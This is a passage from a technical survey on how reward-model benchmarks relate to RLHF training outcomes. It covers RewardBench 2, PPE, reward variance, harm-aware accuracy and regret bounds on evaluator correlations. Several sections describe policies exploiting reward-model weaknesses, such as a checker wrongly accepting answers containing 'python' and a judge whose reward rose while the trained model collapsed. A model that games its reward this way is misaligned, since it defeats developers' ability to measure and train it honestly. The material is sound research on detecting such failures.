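| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A terrible reward model produces a terrible policy. But nine Tulu-based reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7 all produced policies with similar scores, between 59.5 and 60.7. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but barely improved the policy in training.

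Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three models that scored below 45, it is −0.72. A developer choosing among decent reward models is in the second situation, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to have worse PPO results.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should have the same lineage as the policy it trains, meaning that both start from the same family of fine-tuned models. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished version. The pattern also appeared when they scored the same reward models on other accuracy benchmarks. But they tested lineage with only three mismatched reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

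Results from specialised tasks also suggest that accuracy matters when it is low. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, untrained judges ranked only 43% to 52% of pairs correctly, and using one as the reward made the policy worse. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compares two reward models for agents that search the web. Both improved the policy, but the more accurate one raised the share of good results by about ten percentage points more than the other did. This supports using accuracy as a guide, but it is only one comparison.

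### Choosing metrics by their results

Another approach is to train policies first and then see which metrics would have predicted the outcome. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. It also has 2,555 questions with checkable solutions, each with 32 answers from the same model.

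The researchers picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each one scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The nine resulting models received 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. Four of them rated slightly lower than the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

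Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients had almost no correlation with them. Accuracy is itself a form of Kendall tau, but Frick and colleagues calculated the two coefficients by using each reward model to rank 20 language models and comparing that ranking with the human one. A reward model can get this overall ranking right while scoring many individual answers wrongly, and training depends on those scores.

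A reward model's accuracy in its weakest areas predicted the final ratings better than its average accuracy did. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for categories such as maths, coding and hard prompts. The low end of each model's category scores had a correlation of up to 0.80 with the final ratings. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, which would make the worst category matter most.

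The correlation of 0.80 comes from only nine reward models, so by the usual approximation its 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. Even that interval is optimistic, because 0.80 is the best result from many combinations of metric, category and cut-off. The experiments also used only one starting model. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so it gives the policy less opportunity than PPO does to find the reward model's mistakes.

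In the same experiment, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings. This may be partly because all nine reward models were near the top of that leaderboard, where small differences mean little. Another possible cause is that some models were trained on benchmark prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second release of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Two Skywork models were among the nine, and neither improved on the untrained model.

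### Similar accuracy, different policies

These comparisons mix many differences between reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) isolated accuracy by training ten reward models from the same starting point, each with a different share of its training labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations for which they could calculate regret directly. They measured how much of the improvement from optimising the true reward remained when a policy optimised the proxy instead.

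The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. As optimisation continued, the true reward held steady in some combinations and fell in others.

Since these researchers had a "true" reward, they could also test metrics that benchmarks normally can't use. With five answers per prompt, the Pearson correlation with the true scores predicted PPO results about as well as Kendall's coefficient, at 0.685 and 0.686. Accuracy on a single pair per prompt reached 0.642. In this test, ignoring the size of the scores did not make the predictions worse, and using more answers per prompt made them slightly better. But the ten reward models differed mainly in random label noise. Real reward models can share systematic errors, such as a bias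 toward long answers, and those errors may make the size of the scores more important.

Accuracy also depends on whose answers the benchmark uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead if the answers differ from those the policy writes during training. Wen and colleagues tried using answers from the model they were about to optimise. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64.

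*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better answer. Two of these models had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
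| Right verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right verdicts with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right verdicts with a wrong reason, PPE human votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Training a small language model with Qwen3-14B as the judge raised its average score on eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1. When the same model was trained with RRM-32B as the judge instead, its performance collapsed, although the reward kept rising.

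Lai and colleagues attribute the weak correlation between accuracy and trained policies' results to judges that choose the right reply for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a person says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. They therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. Its correlation with the trained policies' results was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

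Most of that contrast seems to come from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models with published results, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but accuracy is informative too. The stricter score depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. It also can't be used for reward models that output only a number.

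In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of creative writing to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after more training, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

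However, that study measured policy quality with a learned judge that also answered directly, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

### What the choice of metric does to a leaderboard

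Researchers often report a "RewardBench 2" score that isn't comparable with the official one. Lai and colleagues, for example, split each item into three pairs and leave out Ties. A reward model that always ranks the right answer second would score 0% on the original format and 67% on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 on the official version and 90.1 on theirs. *RM-OPD* (2026) also splits the items into pairs and uses only the maths and safety domains.

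The format can change the order of models as well as their scores. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can rank long research reports of similar length, using separate sets of two, three and four reports.

| Judge | Best of two | Best of three | Best of four | Exact order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
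| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 30.3% |

GPT-4.1 comes first on pairs but falls far behind when it has to pick from three reports. Gemini is better than Qwen3 at finding the best of four reports but worse at putting all four in order. The last two columns are based on only 33 sets of reports, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Skywork-Reward-V2 led RewardBench 2 when Malik and colleagues published that benchmark, but here it trails general-purpose language models not specially trained as reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied many of the reference scores, which may have favoured the related Gemini model tested here.

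A benchmark's mix of domains affects how it ranks reward models. Malik and colleagues found that training on Skywork data instead of Tulu data raised a reward model's Focus score from 71.3 to 93.7 but lowered its Factuality score from 74.3 to 62.9. The Skywork version has the higher overall average, but a developer who mainly needs factual answers should prefer the Tulu version.

New benchmarks in 2026 have mostly added domains while keeping the same kind of score. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), from October, still uses pairwise accuracy, and presents each pair to generative judges in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. Specialised benchmarks don't always predict downstream results much better than general ones. In counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation with best-of-N results of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a difference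 too small to mean much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's tastes, predicts downstream results better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation is only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

Some failures are hard to see in any of these scores. For example, the original RewardBench rarely exposes a preference for style over substance. RM-Bench tests for this preference by making the worse answer look more polished, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. Planted errors can also inflate accuracy. When Malik and colleagues built their Factuality domain, reward models spotted errors that a language model had been told to make more easily than errors it had made naturally.

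Rare errors are even harder to find. Suppose we test the reward model that overrated C on random pairs of different answers from the original language model. Only 0.4% of the pairs include C, so the model's accuracy is 99.6%, even though best-of-N sampling with this model selects C almost every time when N is large. A benchmark could detect the error by including C among the rejected answers, but its designers would have to know about C in advance.

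## Ranking errors that do and do not hurt training

Pairwise accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. But training depends only on the scores of answers the language model gives, so some mistakes do little harm and a few even help. A language model can also learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

Developers usually train a language model against a reward model with policy gradient, a family of algorithms that includes PPO. At each step, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the scores are nearly equal, the language model hardly changes.

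*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this spread as reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the language model's answers. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random answers. Suppose a reward model gives three common answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the right order, and gives −1 to a terrible answer that almost never appears. This reward model has perfect accuracy but tiny reward variance.

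The paper proves that, to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount, policy gradient needs time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Scaling up all the scores raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient on a few sampled answers.

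To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. They made a sixth proxy by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the sixth proxy and ArmoRM, with all scores on a common scale.

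| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, Pythia's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies did better than ArmoRM itself. Across the six proxies, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six proxies, and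 the negative one for accuracy partly reflects the inclusion of a reward model designed to be accurate and slow.

Reward variance also depends on the language model, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's answers and similar scores to another's. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that high-scoring reward models from a different lineage barely improved their policy. High variance isn't enough for effective training either. In a second experiment, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

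One follow-up, *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025), adjusts the rewards during training to increase their variance.

### Why the best answer can lose probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at individual errors instead of the overall spread. In the simplest version of their setup, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and answers with larger weights are more likely. Under policy gradient, the weight of an answer changes at the rate

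probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Training lowers the weight of answers that score below the average and raises the weight of those that score above it. The increase is slow if an answer is rare, and an above-average answer's probability can still fall if another answer's weight grows faster.

Their main example uses true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, which are the utilities of A, B and C from the running example after dividing by 5 and subtracting 1. The policy starts with a 5% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, and three bad answers like C share the other 45%. The average reward is 0. A's weight grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and B's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. B's weight grows eight times as fast, so A becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward.

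Now suppose a faulty reward function gives B a score of −1, the same as C. The average score is then −0.9, and only A scores above it. The table shows how the policy changes over time under exact gradients. At Shang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, ten units of time correspond to 100 training steps.

| Time | Chance of A, true rewards | Average true reward | Chance of A, B marked down | Average true reward |
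|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.60 | 11% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.70 | 56% | 0.42 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 0.74 | 90% | 0.86 |

With the true rewards, A's probability falls to about 0.02% before it starts to recover, and A needs more than 100,000 steps to reach 50%. Once nearly every answer is B, the scores barely vary and the policy stalls. This is related to low reward variance, but measuring the variance at the start wouldn't reveal it, because the initial variance is higher under the true rewards (0.82) than when B is marked down (0.19).

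Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if A is rare enough at the start. Their theorem concerns the time needed to get close to the best possible reward, so it has little bearing on short runs. In the table, marking B down is worse than using the true rewards until about time 12, because B is nearly as good as A and training on the true rewards reaches B quickly.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

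The same reasoning leads Shang and colleagues to sort errors by their effect on training.

| Error | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad answer | Enough training |
| A bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall there | The bad answer starts out likelier than the best one |
| A wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign: the answer doesn't gain probability | The answer isn't the best one |
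| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign: the policy hardly changes | Training is short enough |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: training can reach the best answer sooner | The mediocre answer starts out likelier than the best one |

The fourth row is consistent with the earlier example, in which a rare, overrated answer ruined best-of-N sampling, because the two involve different amounts of optimisation. The theorem behind this row requires the misjudged answers to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. If the errors are as large as 2 points and we want the policy's probabilities to stay within 10 percentage points of what they would have been without the errors, then in the simple setup the misjudged answers must have a total probability below 5 in a million for one unit of training time, and below 1 in 10⁴⁴ for ten. This condition is sufficient but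 not necessary, so real training may tolerate more, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a long run.

Similarity between answers also matters because, in a real language model, raising the probability of one answer raises the probability of similar ones. If B is similar to A, moving towards B can help the policy reach A, and marking B down may then be a mistake. If raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, the stall gets worse and the policy may never reach A.

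Research on automatic checkers, which mark answers right or wrong in tasks such as maths and coding, reaches a similar conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one controlled arithmetic test, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was an opening "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that overall error rates don't predict such outcomes well.

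Random errors usually do less harm because the policy can't learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones at random. The model predicts that these errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Real training runs can end worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

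### When partial credit causes a stall

Partial credit can have the same effect as B's reward of 0.8. Shang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward function gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both.

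When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because it got no reward until it happened to follow both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both reward functions tended to work well.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends partial credit for the situation where the all-or-nothing runs failed. In its hardest maths run, 70% of training steps had no gradient because the model got every attempt at a question right or every attempt wrong. However, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the gradient also vanishes as a model settles on a partly rewarded fallback answer. Both problems occur because the scores no longer differ. Which one is more likely depends on whether the model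 already produces fully correct answers often enough to learn from them.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn part of this analysis into a new score for reward models, harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy, as in most of RewardBench 2, requires the preferred answer to score highest. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an item as correct if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the language model's own answers to that prompt, which they estimate from ten sampled answers. They reason that a rejected answer below the average won't gain probability, so ranking it too high does little damage.

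We can apply this to the three-option case, with the same starting policy as before and the agents' scores converted to the new scale.

| Scores | A | B | C | EPIC distance from truth | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B marked down | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.46 | 67% | 100% |
| Ordering 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.09 | 67% | 67% |
| Ordering 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 67% | 67% |

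Marking B down ties it with C, which ordinary accuracy counts as an error. Harm-aware accuracy excludes this error because C's score of −1 is below the average of −0.9. It still counts the other two errors because the overrated answers score above the average and would gain probability.

Harm-aware accuracy can also miss an error that matters. If the preferred answer is the best one available and the reward model scores it below average, training will move the model away from it. The item still counts as correct if the rejected answers also score below average, because you can't tell from a ranking whether the preferred answer is excellent or mediocre.

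To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM in place of the true reward. They measured how well each kind of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward. They also calculated regret, here the share of the best achievable gain that a developer would lose by training with the most accurate reward model. The table gives the rank correlation and then the regret, both calculated from their published results for each combination.

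| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14; 26% | 0.29; 0% | −0.24; 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11; 18% | 0.40; 0% | −0.40; 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21; 16% | −0.18; 22% | −0.89; 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34; 3% | 0.34; 3% | 0.18; 6% |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts better for both Llama models and identifies the best reward model for each. For the other two models, it changes the correlation little or not at all, and for OLMo it leads to a worse choice of reward model. Its highest correlation is just under 0.4, and with 13 reward models the 95% interval around that figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. The researchers found similar trends with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward and a GPT model as the judge.

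The first two columns use prompts from the training data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, by contrast, correlated negatively with the results for three of the four language models. The reward model with the highest accuracy on that benchmark produced the smallest gain of the 13 when used to train OLMo. Measuring on the training prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much as not penalizing harmless errors.

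### One reward function, opposite results

One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of the same pairs correctly in every case. It was the best of the 13 for training OLMo and the worst for the other three language models. After training with this reward model, the GPT judge preferred OLMo's new answers to its original ones 63% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the smaller Llama model.

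A distance between two reward functions can't account for such results, because neither function changes when the language model does. The reward function that marks B down is always 0.46 from the true reward under EPIC with equal weights. If the policy starts out giving A 5% of the time, training on that function for long enough beats training on the true reward. If the policy never gives A, every answer it gives scores −1, so training changes nothing, while the true reward would have led it to B. STARC distances have the same limitation, since they depend on how two reward functions rank policies and not on where training starts.

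How much a ranking error hurts also depends on the algorithm. If we use best-of-4 sampling with the same starting policy instead of training it, selecting by the true rewards gives an average reward of 0.76. Selecting with B marked down gives only 0.14, because the four samples usually don't include A, and B and C have the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores.

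Random rewards are an extreme case because they contain no information about the truth. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that training on them raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting explanations, including that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. If so, the gain is better evidence about the model and the test than about the reward.

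### The case for ignoring the policy

Measuring a reward function separately for every policy is often impractical, because developers who publish reward models can't know which language models others will train with them. *Personalized RewardBench* trains one small, fixed policy with each reward model and treats the resulting order as a reflection of the reward models' ability. The internlm result is a reason for caution about this approach, because the order can depend heavily on which policy is fixed. A measure that doesn't depend on any policy avoids this arbitrary choice.

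Errors that seem benign now can also matter under heavier optimisation. In the Pythia experiment, the proxies' early lead over ArmoRM didn't last. With enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall. Training with more accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less change to the language model, measured by KL divergence.

Beneficial errors carry a similar risk. Marking B down helps only because A is available. If a later system uses the same reward function when A is missing, it will be indifferent between B and C. Worst-case regret accounts for this possibility, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't.

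Harm-aware accuracy can also go out of date during training, because it depends on the policy's average score, which changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

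## How much regret a reported correlation allows

Measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own answers requires access to the policy and someone to label the answers. People who choose a reward model, a simulator or an automatic judge often have only a published score for how well it agrees with real results. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) works out the largest loss consistent with such a score. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct. Critics pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

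### Two tables and two decisions

In Viola, an evaluator is anything that stands in for an expensive real result, such as a simulator in place of robot trials. To validate an evaluator, researchers run K candidates on T tasks and record the real outcome and the evaluator's score for each candidate-task pair. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and a point is 0.01.

Researchers usually publish one correlation for the two tables, often pooled over all K × T entries. *H2RBench* (2026), a test of robot simulations, pools all 16 combinations of method and task because rank statistics for a single task, with only four methods, are unstable.

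A team can use the scores to make two different decisions:

- **Per-task choice** takes the highest-scoring candidate on each task. The regret is the best real outcome on the task minus the chosen candidate's outcome, averaged over tasks. Best-of-N sampling is a choice of this kind, with prompts as tasks and answers as candidates.
- **Single deployment** takes the candidate with the highest average score and uses it for everything. The regret is the best average outcome minus that candidate's average outcome.

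For each agreement score, Viola finds the largest regret that any evaluator with that score could cause, assuming ties are broken in favor of the worse option. If that regret is the maximum possible, the score is vacuous, because it rules out no amount of regret.

### The worst case for each score

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the scores, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), for robot simulators in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They objected that Pearson's correlation can change drastically with small differences when all candidates perform about equally well. Rank coefficients have the same fault because they ignore the size of the gaps in real performance, so they count a swap of two nearly equal candidates as much as a swap of a good one and a bad one.

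To compute the MMRV, we take each candidate on each task and find the others that the evaluator puts in the wrong order relative to it. We record the largest difference in true utility between the candidate and any of these others, or 0 if there are none, and average these numbers over all candidates and tasks. Lower is better. In the running example, dividing the true utilities by 10 gives 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Ordering 1 swaps A and B, which are 0.1 apart, so its MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067. Ordering 2 swaps B and C, which are 0.9 apart, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6.

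The table gives the largest regret from choosing a candidate separately for each task. The three correlation coefficients are computed over all entries pooled together, while pairwise accuracy and the MMRV compare candidates only within a task.

| Published score | Largest regret | Three candidates, score of 0.9 | Needed to guarantee five points with five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | at most √(K(1 − r²)/2) | 0.44 | 0.99949 |
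| Kendall τ | K√((1 − τ)/2) | 0.67 | 0.9998 |
| Spearman r_S | K((1 − r_S)/4)^(1/3) | 0.88 | 0.999996 |
| Pairwise accuracy A | (1 − A)K(K − 1)/2 | 0.30 | 0.995 |
| MMRV v | Kv, or Kv/2 if no task has a tie for the top score | 0.15 at v = 0.1, without such ties | 0.02, without such ties |

The Pearson formula gives a simple upper limit on regret. For three candidates at r = 0.9, that limit is 0.53, while Viola's exact formula gives the 0.44 in the table.

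A loss of 0.67 is possible even with a Kendall coefficient of 0.9. Suppose there are 100 tasks with three candidates each, which gives 300 entries and 44,850 pairs. A coefficient of 0.9 allows 2,242 of those pairs to be in the wrong order. Only the 300 pairs that compare two candidates on the same task can affect a per-task choice. In Viola's worst case, the evaluator puts a nearly useless candidate just above a nearly perfect one on 66 tasks. This reverses 66 × 67/2 = 2,211 pairs in all, which is within the allowance, and the average loss is about 0.66.

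### Why small errors add up

Pearson's correlation limits the total squared error, so an evaluator can lose more through many small mistakes than through a few large ones. Suppose the best candidate on a task is better than another by g. An evaluator can make the two tie by moving both scores to the midpoint, which adds 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2 to the squared error. If the tie goes the wrong way, the loss is g. Halving g halves the loss but quarters the squared error, so four mistakes of 0.1 add as much squared error as one mistake of 0.2, but their combined loss is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

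The worst evaluator therefore makes a small mistake on every task. After the best rescaling of its scores, the squared error is (1 − r²) times the outcomes' total squared deviation from their mean, which is at most KT/4 for numbers between 0 and 1. Mistakes of size g on all T tasks require a squared error of at least T × g²/2, so g can be at most √(K(1 − r²)/2). The number of tasks cancels out, so testing on more tasks doesn't lower this limit. Adding candidates raises it, because the total deviation can grow while a wrong choice still requires changing only two scores.

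With enough candidates, a correlation no longer rules out any amount of regret. This is true of correlations at or below 0.71 with five candidates, at or below 0.85 with ten, and of a correlation of 0.9 with fifteen or more. In general, a correlation r across K candidates rules something out only if 1 − r² is less than about 2.92/K.

The MMRV measures mistakes in the same units as the loss. If the evaluator's choice on a task loses g, the best candidate's largest violation is at least g. If the chosen candidate has the top score to itself, so is its own. The average over the task's K candidates is then at least 2g/K, so the regret is at most K/2 times the MMRV. Halving the MMRV therefore halves the limit on the regret, whereas 1 − r² has to fall to about a quarter of its value to halve the limit from a high Pearson correlation.

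The MMRV limits are 0.1 for Ordering 1 and 0.9 for Ordering 2. When all three options are available, the actual losses are 0.1 and 0, but Ordering 2 reaches its limit of 0.9 when A is missing. Viola proves that if any candidates may be missing on any task, the largest possible average loss is the average over tasks of the largest gap between two misranked candidates. This can be much larger than the loss with every candidate available. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, choosing by the simulator lost 1.7 points per task with all six robot policies available, but 14.2 points when each task had only the pair of policies that gave the largest loss.

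### Three evaluators

Viola illustrates the difference between the two decisions with three evaluators, each of which scores candidates A, B and C on three tasks.

| | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Regret, per-task choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.954 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.954 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.171 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluator 1 picks the wrong candidate on one task and loses 0.2 there. Evaluator 2 does so on all three tasks, although its correlation is the same to three digits. Using C for every task would have lost only 0.167, so a team would do better to ignore Evaluator 2's choices. The limit of 3/2 × MMRV equals the actual loss for all three evaluators.

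Evaluator 3 ranks the candidates correctly on every task but gives its highest average score to B, the worst candidate overall. A team that deployed B would lose 0.2.

A smaller example from Viola's proofs shows how this can happen. One candidate succeeds 60% of the time on the first task and never on the second. Another never succeeds on the first and succeeds 50% of the time on the second. The first candidate has the higher average success rate, 30% compared with 25%. Suppose an evaluator gives the first candidate 0.1 and 0 on the two tasks, and the second 0 and 0.9. The evaluator ranks the candidates correctly on each task, but their average scores are 0.05 and 0.45, so the team deploys the second candidate.

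Scores that compare candidates only within tasks, such as the MMRV, pairwise accuracy and the average of within-task correlations, cannot rule out a deployment loss, because stretching one task's scores changes the candidates' averages without changing their order on any task. A pooled correlation also depends on the levels across tasks. In one validation of a learned video simulator, with three robot policies and 17 tasks, even a perfect MMRV would still allow a deployment loss of 52 points. The actual pooled correlation of 0.785, combined with the table of real outcomes, rules out any loss.

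### What published scores guarantee

Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers that test robot evaluators against real trials. None guarantees that per-task choices lose at most five points. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports the highest, 0.995, for five robot policies on one task, but it still allows a loss of 14.4 points. The MMRV for the same comparison is 0.008, which limits the loss to 4 points. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight versions of a policy, and its correlation of 0.88 allows a loss of at least 70 points, while its MMRV of 0.03 allows at most 24. Still, the MMRV guarantees a loss of at most five points in only 7 of the 48 robot validations that report it.

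The larger audits have more candidates, so nearly all of their correlations are vacuous.

| What the evaluators compare | Candidates | Correlations | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 10–20 | 702 | 673 |
| Training datasets, using small models | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Answers to a question, using reward models | 32 | 70 | 70 |
| Neural network designs, without training them | 15,625 | 13 | 13 |
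| Total | | 798 | 766 |

These counts use only the correlation and the number of candidates. Adding the table of real outcomes gives tighter limits on regret, but they are rarely tight enough. For translation, the correlation then guarantees a regret of at most five points in 21 of the 702 cases, all from one competition where no choice could lose that much. The MMRV guarantees this in 122 cases.

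### RewardBench 2 and PPE

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results across 113 reward models. With that many candidates, any correlation below 0.987 puts no limit on regret. They describe a good accuracy score as necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of up to 0.80 for PPE over nine reward models, which is below the threshold of about 0.84 for nine. Suppose four of the nine reward models produce perfect policies and five produce useless ones. A benchmark gives the same high score to the four good models and one useless one, and the same low score to the other four. The correlation is exactly 0.80, but someone who picks one of the top scorers may get the useless one.

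The stakes in the actual experiment were much smaller. The nine trained models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1172 to 1216, and with a 44-point gap, people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Even when a correlation is too low to rule out picking the worst candidate, that candidate may not be much worse than the best.

Viola also audited the reward models, using best-of-32 sampling on PPE's questions with checkable answers. Frick and colleagues had dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, so choosing a wrong answer always loses the full 100 points. The audit covered 14 scorers, one of which measured only length, on five benchmarks.

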